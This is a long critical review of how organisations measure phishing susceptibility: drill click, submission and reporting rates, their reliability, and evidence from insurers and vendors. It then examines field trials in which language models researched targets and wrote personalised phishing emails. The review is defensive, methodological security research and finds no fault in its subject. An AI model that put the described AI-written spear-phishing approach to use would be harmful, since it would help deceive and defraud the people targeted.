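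One possible reason is that both had the same effect of alerting people. Because the experiment reports only how employees responded to a fraudulent request, it can't show whether they became better at recognising fraud or merely more reluctant to enter their password anywhere. For passwords, reluctance may be all the ministry needs, but it would be a problem if employees also stopped using genuine login pages they needed for work.

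Laboratory tests can separate skill at spotting fraud from general caution, but they change how attentive people are. Drills keep attention normal but usually record only responses to fraud. Zhuo and colleagues note that a laboratory test may also display emails differently from participants' usual email program. A spoofed address that is obvious in a large screenshot may be hidden on a phone.

### Measuring both in the same people

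Researchers can combine the methods by checking laboratory results against covert ones, as Hakim and colleagues did for emails. Their test included 84 phishing emails from an earlier field experiment, in which 158 people had each received 21 of them without knowing that the study was about phishing. Emails that seemed less suspicious in the laboratory had drawn more clicks in the field, but the correlation was weak, at −0.22. It was weak partly because each email had gone to only about 40 people in the field, and 40 of the 84 emails got no clicks, so the clicks couldn't show which of those emails was the most convincing.

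Laboratory ratings can predict which emails draw clicks in the field without predicting which people will click. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues therefore measured both test performance and field behavior in the same 182 adults, aged 18 to 90. Participants took a shortened version of the Arizona test, with 20 phishing and 20 safe emails, and were scored on how well they told the two apart. The researchers also sent each participant two phishing emails a day for 30 days without telling them, and recorded who opened the emails, clicked the links and submitted information.

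People who were worse at telling fraudulent from legitimate mail in the laboratory were somewhat more susceptible in real life. The correlation was −0.21 (rough 95% interval −0.34 to −0.07), so the laboratory score accounted for about 4% of the variation in the covert results. The link is probably real but unlikely to be strong.

The scoring may have hidden a stronger correlation. The researchers gave participants one point for each of the three actions they took at least once, so someone who clicked on one of 60 emails scored the same as someone who clicked on 30. Opening an email also counted as a sign of susceptibility, although people usually have to open a message to judge it. However, older participants did worse in both tests. Because the sample spans seven decades, age alone could produce some of the correlation, and the test might be less informative about colleagues of similar age.

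All 60 covert emails in this study were fraudulent, so the researchers measured caution towards legitimate mail only in the laboratory. An organisation could measure it in drills by including legitimate messages and recording how people respond to both kinds. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, for instance, sent control messages alongside phishing ones in their study of repeat clickers.

People ignore legitimate links for many reasons besides suspicion. In the role-play about Pat Jones, between 25% and 31% of participants said they would click on each of the legitimate emails, compared with 20% to 44% for the phishing ones. If not clicking counted as suspicion, the average rates would give a $d'$ of about −0.2, which would mean that participants trusted the phishing emails slightly more than the legitimate ones. Probably few of them wanted what the legitimate emails offered, such as a free month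 of Netflix.

A better legitimate message is one that everyone has to act on, such as a compulsory staff survey. Suppose an organisation trains a randomly chosen half of its staff, and 8% of them click on a lure compared with 12% of the rest. If 85% of each half complete the survey on time, the training has probably improved their judgement. If completion among the trained half drops to 70%, and some of them report the survey to the security team as phishing, much of the drop in clicks comes from general distrust. The survey invitation should look about as unusual as the lure, for instance by coming from an outside company, because even very cautious staff are unlikely to suspect a message in a familiar format.

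## Whether drill results predict real compromise

If drills measure a real weakness, people who do badly in them should later suffer more real incidents. Few researchers have checked whether they do. In the most direct test, *Replication*, Canfield and colleagues compared people's scores on a phishing-detection task with security problems on their home computers. The task was the laboratory exercise described earlier, so the study provides only indirect evidence about drills.

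The 98 participants, mostly students and retirees, had let researchers install monitoring software on their home computers. The researchers checked the web addresses participants visited against Google's list of dangerous sites, and counted a file as malicious if more than one antivirus scanner flagged it. Scores on the task correlated with scores on a questionnaire about security intentions, but not with visits to dangerous sites or with malicious software or files on the computers.

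This null result is weak evidence. In *Better Beware*, Canfield and colleagues found malicious files on 84 of the 93 computers with usable data, which left only nine clean ones for comparison. With groups of these sizes, a study can reliably detect only a very large difference in scores, of about one standard deviation. Bugs in the monitoring software also made file counts unreliable, so a computer with one malicious file counted the same as one with hundreds. And many of the files may have had nothing to do with phishing, since people who had installed more software were more likely to have them.

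The one positive finding in the same data was that people whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files (a correlation of −0.27). But the researchers compared several measures of confidence with several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, and this result also depends on the nine clean computers.

### Evidence from companies and insurers

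Elevate Security, which sells software for managing employee risk, published an analysis of 114,000 users by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Training was associated with slightly lower click rates in drills but had no significant effect in real attacks. If that is right, an organisation can lower its click rate without becoming safer. However, real incidents are rare, so a slight benefit would be hard to detect, and organisations often give extra training to people who have already failed, which makes training look less effective. Elevate Security also had a commercial interest in showing that training isn't enough.

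Insurers have better records of harm. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched questionnaires about organisations' security with a year of insurance claims and notices of possible claims. Organisations that didn't run phishing drills at least once a year were 1.76 times as likely to have had a claim or notice.

The 1.76 ratio concerns whether organisations hold drills, not how well their staff do in them. It also doesn't show that drills prevent incidents, because about 89% of organisations ran them and the rest may have neglected other precautions too. The analysts looked at each precaution separately, although they acknowledge that the precautions go together in practice. By the same method, organisations that required multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for administrator accounts were slightly *more* likely to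 have a claim, with a ratio of 0.85, but that doesn't mean the extra login step causes breaches.

Marsh McLennan's updated *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) ranked awareness training and phishing tests fourth among the precautions associated with fewer claims. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reported that realistic drills and up-to-date content were more strongly linked to good outcomes than the number of training sessions was. Again, these are features of the programme, not measures of how staff performed in drills.

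Some publications describe drill results as if they measured real compromises. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations, reports that training halved "successful compromise rates", but the emails were simulations. KnowBe4 (2026) announced that training "slashes risk to 4.2%", a figure also based on simulated messages, 42 million in total.

None of these works compares employees' drill results with their own later incidents, so whether drills predict real compromise remains largely untested. A company could make the comparison, but it would need many incidents. Suppose criminals steal passwords from 20 of its 2,000 employees each year. In the model used earlier for repeat clicks, about 11% of staff click at least twice in five drills. These people would account for about two of the 20 incidents if they faced the same risk as everyone else,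 and about four if they faced twice the risk. Chance could easily produce either number, and detecting a doubled risk reliably would take more than 100 incidents, or over five years of data.

Visits to real phishing sites are more common than stolen passwords, so they would give an answer sooner. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a study by researchers from Arizona State University, PayPal, Google and Samsung, recorded 4.8 million people visiting phishing pages in one year, excluding crawlers. A company whose web filter logs such visits could match them with drill results. It would have to allow for how many real phishing emails each employee receives, because criminals may target the accounts team far more often than the warehouse. It would also have to allow for any extra protection it gives repeat clickers. If that protection works, these employees will have few incidents, and drill results will seem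 not to predict incidents.

### Which action an attack depends on

Until there is more evidence on outcomes, an organisation can at least measure the action a likely attack requires. In Yahoo's *Phishing Test Click-Rate Metrics* (2021), Josh Schwartz of the company's security team explains why it stopped using click rates. He argues that merely visiting a page now rarely harms a computer with up-to-date software. The attacks his team saw most often tried to steal login details or redirect payments. People also click links all day at work, so he considers it futile to train them to stop.

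All of Yahoo's drills lead to an imitation of its staff login page. The team makes the lure as tempting as it can, because an attacker would, and counts the people who enter a username and password. It divides that count by the number of emails sent to get the submission rate, and by the number of people who reached the page to get what it calls the credential capture rate.

The capture rate can rise even when security improves. Suppose a company sends 1,000 emails, 200 people reach the page and 110 enter their details. That is 55% of the people who reached the page (the capture rate) and 11% of everyone emailed (the submission rate). After training, the warier people no longer click, so only 100 reach the page, and 80 of them enter their details. The submission rate falls to 8%, but the capture rate rises to 80% because the people who still click are the least suspicious.

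A submission rate can also fall without anyone getting better at spotting fraud. Schwartz recommends password managers, which normally fill in a password only on the site it belongs to, and WebAuthn, a login standard that ties each login to the genuine site. Both make it harder to give a password away by habit. If the submission rate falls for this reason, the reduction in risk is real, but it is weak evidence that staff are less susceptible to other kinds of manipulation.

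Some submissions would not help a real attacker. In *Phake phishing*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar passes on reports from security testers that some people knowingly enter false details, including insults meant for the attacker. A company would have to check the passwords people type to exclude these, which raises the data-protection concerns mentioned earlier. Even a genuine password may be useless to an attacker if the account needs a second proof of identity. However, Fortra's *2025 phishing simulation benchmark report* describes phishing kits that get around this by relaying the victim's whole login to the real service.

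| Attack | What the victim has to do | Closest measure in a drill | What can still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft | Enter a password on a false page | Submission rate | A login method that works only on the real site |
| Malware on a web page | Visit the page | Click rate | Up-to-date software |
| Malware in a file | Open the file and sometimes allow it to run | Share who open it or allow it to run | Blocking of unknown programs |
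| Payment fraud | Send money or change bank details | Share who reply or start the payment | A call to a known phone number |

The reporting rate relates to how likely the organisation is to find out about any of these attacks in time to limit it.

### What vendors recommended in 2026

Companies that sell drills disagree about which measure matters most. In Fortra's benchmark of about 14 million simulated messages, the click rate was 5.42%, the submission rate was 1.99% and the reporting rate was 10.5%. In Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments*, Fortra researcher John Wilson calls click rate the most important metric because a single click can install malware even if nobody enters a password. He warns that putting reporting first could flood the security team with false alarms.

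Wilson's argument depends on how often a click leads to an infection. In the British case described earlier, the malware failed to launch properly after 13 of 14 clicks because the machines were up to date. Fortra's own report also rates entering a password or opening an attachment as significantly more serious than clicking. Its figures for individual industries, which are vendor data and may reflect different lures, show how much the ranking depends on the measure:

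| Industry | Click rate | Submission rate | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 5.21% | 0.37% | 30.98% |
| Defence | 13.02% | 3.65% | 24.83% |
| Insurance | 12.76% | 2.02% | 0.43% |
| Gaming | 8.20% | 16.39% | 0.00% |

Defence and insurance employees clicked at nearly the same rate, but defence employees reported about 58 times as often. Click rates alone would make the two workforces look equally exposed.

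The gaming figures look unreliable because they show twice as many submissions as clicks, and people normally have to click before they can submit anything. The sample may be tiny, since five clicks and ten submissions among 61 recipients would give exactly these percentages, although larger numbers could too. The reporting rate is zero, as it is for broadcasting and the whole Middle East, which may mean the platform wasn't recording reports. Fortra nevertheless concludes that more than 16% of gaming employees were willing to enter their passwords.

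Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026), which also uses vendor data, covers 123,692 users and defines resilience as fewer clicks, fewer password leaks and more reports. Combining the measures avoids the problem with defence and insurance, but the three don't always improve together. According to Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, clicks fell by 27% and leaks by 41% between the six-month and twelve-month stages of Pistachio's programme, but reports also fell by 19%.

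Pistachio emphasises that users reported 1.8 messages for each one they clicked at twelve months, up from 1.3 at three months. Between six and twelve months, both clicks and reports fell, and the ratio rose only because clicks fell faster. The stages also compare overlapping but different groups of people, and users received an average of 3.5 drills at six months but 2.8 at twelve. If the figures count actions per person, having fewer drills could explain much of the fall in clicks and reports.

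### The chance that someone clicks

An attacker who needs a way into an organisation may need only one person to make a mistake. If $n$ people receive the message and each clicks with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click is:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With a click rate of 2% and 200 recipients, the chance of at least one click is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. Halving the click rate to 1% lowers that chance only to 87%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.35% to lower it to 50%. McKerchar therefore argues that a drop from 30% to 20%, or even to 10%, doesn't mean much. The number of clicks falls in proportion, which leaves fewer accounts and machines to clean up, but the attacker still gets in.

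Click rates matter more when fewer people receive the message. If an attacker writes to 20 people, the chance of at least one click is 33% at a 2% click rate and 18% at a 1% click rate.

Clicks aren't independent, because some lures work on many people and others on almost nobody. Suppose half of all attacks have a click rate of 0.1% and the other half 3.9%. The average is 2%, but the chance that an attack on 200 people gets at least one click is 59%, compared with 98% if every attack had a 2% click rate. The successful attacks then tend to catch several people at once.

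Differences between people don't have the same effect. If 8 of the 200 employees click half the time and the rest never do, the average is again 2%, but the chance of at least one click is 99.6%. Cyentia Institute's *High Risk Users and Where to Find Them*, based on Elevate Security's data, attributes 80% of phishing incidents to 4% of users. If those users receive the message, the risk can be high despite a low average. But as with repeat clicks, chance alone would concentrate rare incidents in a small share of the staff.

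Technical protection changes the chance of compromise more than most training could. The table shows the chance that an attack on 200 people causes at least one compromise. The first row assumes that every click causes one.

| Situation | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|
| Click rate of 2%, no protection | 98% |
| Click rate of 1%, no protection | 87% |
| Click rate of 2%, but a filter lets only 50 of the 200 messages through | 64% |
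| Click rate of 2%, and 1 click in 20 does harm | 18% |
| Click rate of 1%, and 1 click in 20 does harm | 10% |

Halving the click rate makes little difference to the risk of compromise without technical protection, but nearly halves it when protection makes most clicks harmless. Training and technical protection therefore complement each other.

The last two rows apply only if protection fails on each computer independently. If every computer runs the same software, they may all be safe or all be vulnerable. With a 5% chance that all are vulnerable and a click rate of 2%, the chance of a compromise is about 5% instead of 18%, but a successful attack will infect about four machines on average.

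### What a reporting rate measures

When an attack reaches many inboxes, one prompt report lets the security team block the phishing site and remove the remaining copies. Sophos therefore counts reports instead of clicks in its own drills and measures how quickly they arrive.

The formula for the chance of at least one click also applies to reports. If each of 200 recipients has a 2% chance of reporting a message, the security team has a 98% chance of receiving at least one report. A higher reporting rate mainly makes the first report arrive sooner. Suppose that $r$ people will report the message, $s$ will submit a password, and both groups act equally fast. Each of these actions is then equally likely to come first, so the chance that a report comes before any submission is $r/(r+s)$. At Fortra's average rates, 200 recipients produce about 21 reports and 4 submissions, so the chance is 84%.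 It will be lower if people who fall for a message act faster than people who examine it. An early report also helps only once someone acts on it.

Reporting also seems to be a more consistent habit than clicking. In the university data, Hydari and colleagues found that employees who had reported one drill reported the next 42.63% of the time, compared with 4.11% for those who had not. Applying the method used earlier for clicks gives a single drill a reliability of about 0.39 for reporting, compared with 0.11 for clicking. Ranking employees by how often they reported across five drills would have a reliability of about 0.76. But employees may report consistently because they recognise drills. Reporting also isn't simply the opposite of clicking, since the study's main model estimates that clicking in one drill makes people slightly more likely to report the next.

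Some employees report drills because they recognise them as drills. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company*, one person recognised the message from the parameters in its web address, which drill platforms commonly use to identify the recipient. Someone who looks for such signs could report every drill and still miss a real attack. Incentives may encourage this habit. Yahoo reports its drill results to senior managers to encourage friendly competition, and Sophos sends a positive message to everyone who reports a drill. Either practice could instead make employees more vigilant in general.

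A reporting rate can also rise because people report more email of every kind. Suppose that 1 email in 392 is phishing, as estimated earlier, and that employees report 10% of phishing emails and 1% of legitimate ones. For every 10 reports of phishing, the security team will receive about 391 reports of legitimate mail. If training doubles both rates, the drill will show twice as many reports, but the team will also have to search through twice as many false alarms, as Wilson fears. A drill's reporting rate should therefore appear alongside the share of all reported emails that turn out to be malicious.

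Comparisons of reporting rates between organisations also depend on how easy it is to report. Sophos gives its staff a large, prominent button that forwards the message automatically. Where people have to write to a help desk, equally suspicious employees may delete the email instead. Differences between employers, such as the reporting tools they provide, may explain reporting rates better than language, the factor Help Net Security points to. French speakers reported 19.55% of Fortra's drills in France but only 4.98% in Canada. CREST's *Phishing your staff* warns that fear of punishment can also stop people from reporting incidents, and people who have just clicked have the most to fear.

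Organisations can check whether drill results predict real behaviour more easily for reporting than for clicking, because they don't have to wait for someone to give away a password. Whenever a real phishing email gets past the filter, they can count how many recipients reported it and how long the first report took. The drill measures something useful if the departments that report the most drill emails also report the most real attacks; otherwise, staff in those departments may only have learned to recognise drills.

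## What click rates show in trials of AI-written phishing

Field trials of AI-written phishing count clicks much as company drills do. Two of these trials produced different results on whether AI can match a human expert. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report that AI and human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) report click rates of 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for emails personalised by a human.

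### The trial behind the 54% figure

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. Their first account of the trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), was mentioned earlier for its follow-up questions to participants. The researchers randomly assigned the recruits to four groups and sent each person one email. The published percentages correspond to the counts below.

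| Group | Email | Clicked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One adapted spam message | 3 of 26 (12%) | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | One message written by the researchers | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35% to 72% |
| AI | A separate message for each person, written by the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 26 (54%) | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | The same, with corrections by the researchers | 14 of 25 (56%) | 37% to 73% |

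From these results, Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed "on par" with human experts. The two click rates are almost identical, but the groups were so small that this could easily be a coincidence. The 95% interval for the difference runs from AI doing about 26 percentage points worse to about 26 points better. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a large difference, such as the one between the AI and control groups, but showing that two methods are about equally good takes far more people. To measure the difference to within 5 points either way, they would have needed about 770 people in each group.

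The same problem affects the researchers' conclusion that human help is already becoming redundant. In the group with human help, they changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by a word or two. Their conclusion may be right, but groups of 26 and 25 are too small for a difference of 2 percentage points to support it.

### One email stood for all human experts

All 24 people in the human-expert group received the same email, which invited students from any discipline to apply for research projects. The trial therefore measured how well one email worked, and another expert might have written a much better or worse one. By comparison, click rates for the ten lures at UC San Diego Health ranged from 2% to 31%.

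The AI also had an advantage because it searched the web for each recipient and tailored the email to that person's work, whereas the human experts' email was aimed at university people in general. The comparison is relevant to an attacker choosing between these two approaches, but it doesn't show how AI compares with an expert who researches each target.

A formatting mistake makes the human result even harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link covered the remaining 25 words of the email as well as the few words intended. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues compare the 73% with the 54% for the whole group, which includes the same 11 people.

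The difference between eight of 11 and five of 13 could be due to chance (p = 0.12). But if the mistake increased clicks, the human email as designed did worse than the AI emails, not equally well. The researchers suggest that the large link may have attracted attention or made the email seem more human. People scrolling on a phone may also have tapped it by accident, and they would count as deceived although they never meant to open anything.

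Heiding and colleagues also present the result as a sign of progress, since AI had needed human help to match experts a year earlier. According to Czybik and colleagues, an earlier study of 112 participants by Heiding's group found click rates of up to 44% for AI emails and up to 79% for human ones. The gap closed mainly because the human rate was 25 points lower in the new trial, while the AI rate was 10 points higher. The two trials used different lures and participants, so neither change is good evidence of how fast AI is improving.

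### What a click meant for the recruits

The recruits agreed to receive targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation. The researchers didn't mention phishing or say they would track clicks. An email about a recruit's own field of research was roughly what they had agreed to receive, so some may have clicked because they thought it was part of the study. The control email looked more like ordinary spam and less like what they had signed up for. The sign-up may therefore have widened the gap in click rates between the control group and the others.

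Clicking could also be a sensible response to the email. One participant explained, "I am studying the mentioned subject and am applying for similar research programs." For someone in that position, the mistake would be entering a password or paying a fee later. The link led to a survey about the study, so the trial has no submission rate. Participants' comments do suggest that tailoring increased trust. About 40% of those who answered in the AI groups said that personalisation had made the email more trustworthy, compared with about 20% in the human-expert group and none in the control group.

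The control email offered a generic research workshop that recipients had to pay for, whereas the AI example that Heiding and colleagues published invited its recipient to collaborate on research. People may have ignored the workshop because they didn't want to pay. The gap between the two groups is too large to put down to chance (the interval is about 17 to 61 percentage points), but the trial can't show how much of it came from the AI, the tailoring or the more attractive offer.

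Recruits also stated their university and field when they signed up, which helped the AI tool find the right person online. The researchers rated 88% of the resulting profiles as accurate and sufficient. An attacker who starts with only an email address might identify fewer people correctly.

According to the 2024 version, only 60 of the 101 recruits were active, meaning they clicked or claimed the gift card within a week. The researchers infer that some people may not have been checking their email, which would make the true click rates higher. The reasoning is sound, but the 60 can't serve as a new denominator, because they include all 44 people who clicked and leave out anyone who read the email, distrusted it and didn't bother to claim $5. The click rate is 44% among all recruits and 73% among active ones, and the rate among people who saw the email probably lies in between.

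Inactive recruits also distort the study's comparison of how well AI models and people detect phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues counted everyone who had not clicked as having detected the fraud, including any recruit who never opened their inbox that week.

Automated clicks are unlikely to explain the main result. The emails went through ordinary commercial filters without an exemption, and the researchers don't describe removing clicks made by software. But scanners should have opened links in the control emails too, and those emails received only three clicks. If all three were false and the filters treated both kinds of email alike, the correction formula given earlier would reduce the AI rate only from 54% to 48%.

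### A trial with 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues ran their trial as part of the regular phishing drills at TU Braunschweig, a German university. They searched the web for the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found public information linked to 4,010. For 3,310 of these, language models summarised the information in a profile and wrote a personalised email. For another 100, chosen at random, a researcher with phishing expertise did the same by hand, spending five minutes per person on research and two on writing.

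The remaining 4,331 employees received one of two generic lures, either a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier drills or a staff-survey invitation written by GPT-4o. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Published rate | Clicks divided by delivered emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
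| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails, which slightly understates how effective the AI was. They say that they divide clicks by delivered emails, and they do so for the other three rates, but for this one they mistakenly divided the 330 clicks by the 3,310 emails sent. The correct rate is 10.4%.

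### Comparing like with like

A bigger problem is that the personalised and generic emails went to different kinds of employees. Only employees with public information about them could receive a personalised email, but 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to employees without any. If the two groups differ in how often they click on emails in general, the comparison mixes that difference with the effect of personalisation.

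Czybik and colleagues anticipated this. They sent the generic lures to 600 randomly chosen employees with public information and list the results in an appendix. Of the 547 emails delivered, 32 (5.9%) led to a click, compared with 3.6% among employees without public information.

The rate may be lower partly because more of the accounts without public information were out of use. Delivery failed for 17% of the generic emails sent to them, compared with 9% for employees with public information. Abandoned accounts that still accept mail lower the click rate.

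The fair comparison is among people about whom public information was available, where the click rate was 10.4% for AI-personalised emails and 5.9% for generic ones. Personalisation therefore multiplied the click rate by 1.8 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.5). Dividing by emails sent gives a ratio of 1.9, so the choice of denominator hardly matters here. The effect is substantial and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is well short of tripling.

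Czybik and colleagues give a factor of 2.74 in their text, which matches the click rate for all personalised emails (10.81%) divided by the rate for all generic ones (3.94%). The 10.81% includes clicks on human-written emails, so it doesn't measure AI's performance alone. Excluding those emails lowers the factor to 2.6, and limiting the comparison to people with public information lowers it to 1.8.

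The factor also depends on which generic lure is the baseline. Among people with public information, AI-personalised emails got 2.1 times the click rate of the human-written password message, but only 1.5 times that of the AI-written survey invitation. The second difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Staff may have recognised the password message, since it closely resembled ones from earlier drills.

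The length of a person's profile made a difference too:

| Profile | AI-personalised emails | Generic emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

For people with long profiles, the personalised emails did hardly any better than the generic ones. Czybik and colleagues suspect that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, which made the emails less specific. Their evidence for this is thin, because the median share of profile words that reappeared in the email was 0.17 for long profiles and 0.18 for the others.

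Differences between the recipients may be a better explanation. People with long profiles are probably more senior, and senior academics receive many unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations. That could make them quick to ignore a personalised invitation, even though they clicked on generic lures about as often as everyone else. The researchers didn't assign profile lengths at random, so we can't tell from the trial which explanation is right.

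### What limits the Braunschweig results

A week before the first emails, the employees received notice of the drill, with instructions to delete anything suspicious and not to click on links even if they suspected a drill. Baillon's ministry experiment suggests that warnings like this reduce the number of people who fall for phishing. Czybik and colleagues therefore call their click rates a lower bound on what such attacks could achieve.

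That is plausible for the click rates themselves, but not for the factor of 1.8, because the warning could have made personalisation look more effective than it is. Suppose 12% of people would click on a generic lure without a warning and 16% on a personalised one, a factor of 1.3. If the warning makes people suspicious mainly of obvious lures, the rates might fall to 6% and 11%, and the factor would rise to 1.8.

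The personalised and generic emails also differed in subject. Most of the personalised ones concerned conferences, collaborations, seminars or administrative matters, while the generic ones asked people to reset a password or fill in a survey. An academic may click on a conference invitation because conferences are part of the job, whether or not it mentions their research. To isolate the effect of personalisation, the researchers could have sent some of the AI's personalised emails to a randomly chosen colleague of the intended recipient, changing only the name. Those emails would have differed from the other personalised ones only in how well they fitted the recipient.

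Like Heiding and colleagues, the Braunschweig researchers measured only clicks, and each click led to a page explaining the drill. They invited people who had clicked to answer a questionnaire, but only 19 completed it, too few to tell how many had believed the email, how many were merely curious and how many had clicked by mistake.

They also don't describe removing automated fetches. The university had put the sending server on its spam filter's allowlist, which should have prevented some scans. Only 3.2% of the AI-written survey invitations to people without public information led to a recorded click, so the chance of a false click was probably not much above 3% if it was the same for every email.

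False clicks shrink the ratio between two click rates, so they would have made personalisation look less effective. If each email had a 3.2% chance of a false click, removing those clicks would lower the rates from 10.4% and 5.9% to about 7.4% and 2.7%, and raise the ratio from 1.8 to 2.7. The emails came from several domains, so this correction would be wrong if scanners scrutinised some sender domains more than others.

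### AI against human experts

The comparison between AI and the human expert at Braunschweig has fewer of these problems. The researchers chose the 100 recipients at random from the employees who had public information available about them. The human worked from the same kind of material as the AI and used the same sender identities, so the emails covered similar subjects. The human's emails had a click rate of 24.2% (95% interval 17% to 34%), and even the lower end of that interval is well above the AI's 10.4%.

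One person wrote all the human emails, so the result may reflect that researcher more than experts in general. But each recipient got a different email, so the result depends much less on a single lucky idea than the human result in Heiding and colleagues' trial does.

Czybik and colleagues also used weaker models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that ran on a single graphics card. They chose these partly to protect employees' data and partly because a secretive attacker might avoid commercial services. Heiding and colleagues used two of the leading commercial models of 2024. More capable models have since replaced both kinds, so neither trial shows how today's best models compare with experts.

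Czybik and colleagues treat the click rate for the human-written emails as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but nothing in the trial supports that limit. A model or another researcher could do better than the one researcher who spent seven minutes on each email. Czybik and colleagues also report that ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models in a small test with volunteers. They didn't measure clicks in that test, and their results for long profiles show that more information about a person doesn't always lead to more clicks.

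The table compares the two trials. Each figure is the click rate for AI-personalised emails divided by the click rate for the alternative, with a 95% interval. A value of 1 means no difference.

| AI-personalised emails compared with | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues, people with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic emails | 4.7 (1.5 to 14) | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5) |
| Emails by a human expert | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.7) | 0.4 (0.3 to 0.6) |

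In both trials, tailored AI emails got more clicks than the generic lures. The Braunschweig estimate of 1.8 is more trustworthy and lies within the smaller trial's wide interval. Neither trial separates the effect of tailoring from the effect of a more appealing subject.

These trials do not support the claim that AI matches human experts. The smaller trial's results are compatible with AI being much better or much worse, and it compared the AI with a single human email. In the Braunschweig trial, the expert clearly did better than the AI, but this finding applies only to one expert and a set of small models.

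The trials appear to contradict each other on this point when the difference is measured as a ratio, but not in percentage points. The 14-point gap at Braunschweig is well within the smaller trial's range of 26 points either way, but the Braunschweig ratio of 0.4 is below the smaller trial's interval. If the discrepancy is real, the stronger models, the weaker human competition or the recruits' interest in research offers could explain it. The trials differ in all three, so comparing them can't show which one matters.

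The absolute click rates don't carry over from one trial to the other. AI-personalised emails got clicks from 54% of recruits in the trial by Heiding and colleagues, but only 10.4% of forewarned staff in Braunschweig. Heiding and colleagues estimate that an attacker would make a profit of about $66 an hour from AI phishing, after subtracting the average American wage they could have earned instead. With the Braunschweig click rate, the same calculation gives a loss of about $18 an hour.

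Their estimate also needs the probability that a click leads to money. No phishing study had a credible figure, so they borrowed one from online marketing, where the median share of visitors who become customers is 2.35%. They tried values from 0.6% to 7.9%. At the lowest value, phishing with the click rate they measured loses money if labor is valued at American wages. Click data alone can't narrow this range.

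### Other field trials

Czybik and colleagues summarise three larger trials that tested AI-written lures without tailoring them to individuals. Weinz and colleagues sent phishing emails to 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. Click rates on the AI-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and in some cases these emails did better than traditional phishing. Bethany and colleagues studied 9,129 people at a university and found that AI could match human writers at lateral phishing, in which the email appears to come from inside the organisation. Sniegowski's master's thesis covered 23,743 people and found that AI-written emails often seemed more credible.

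The Braunschweig trial fits with the result from Bethany and colleagues. Its generic lures got similar click rates, 3.7% when AI wrote them and 4.1% when a human did. The mix of recipients isn't a problem here, because the researchers divided both kinds of employee equally between the two lures. But they asked GPT-4o for three emails and picked the best one themselves, so the AI's result partly depended on human selection.

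All of these trials used fixed templates, so they tested only a small number of different emails. Having many recipients doesn't make up for this, as with the nine lures at the fintech company.

Suppose an AI and a human are equally good at writing lures, and click rates vary among each author's emails with a standard deviation of 8 points. If researchers test one email by each, luck alone will typically produce a difference of about 11 points, however many people receive the emails. With 30 emails by each, the typical difference falls to about 2 points. To compare authors, researchers should therefore test many emails by each, even if fewer people receive each one. The personalised emails at Braunschweig meet this condition because every recipient got a different one.

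### How 54% became a general figure

The results of the trial with 101 recruits are now quoted without any mention of the recruits. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026), which covers a report on email security by the software company Kaseya, gives a click rate of 54% for AI-generated phishing emails and 12% for standard malicious messages. The article gives no source for these figures, but they match those of Heiding and colleagues and probably come from their trial.

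The figures have also returned to academic research. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing*, credit "industry reports" with the finding that AI-enabled phishing operations achieved click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. If the figures do come from the trial, they represent 14 clicks by 26 recruits and three clicks by 26 others, though a reader would assume that someone had measured the success of real criminals.

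In this form, the comparison also leaves out details needed to interpret it. The "standard" or "traditional" phishing was a single adapted spam email that advertised a paid workshop. Without the human-expert email, the whole difference between 12% and 54% seems to come from using AI. The trial does not support that reading, because the human-expert email made a more attractive offer than the spam email and got the same click rate as the AI.

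These numbers could easily mislead a security team. An organisation with 4,000 employees that used 54% as a forecast would expect about 2,160 people to click on an AI-written attack. The Braunschweig trial's rate would give about 415, and the rate for its generic AI-written lure about 150.

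## Ratings, stated intentions and simulated victims in AI tests

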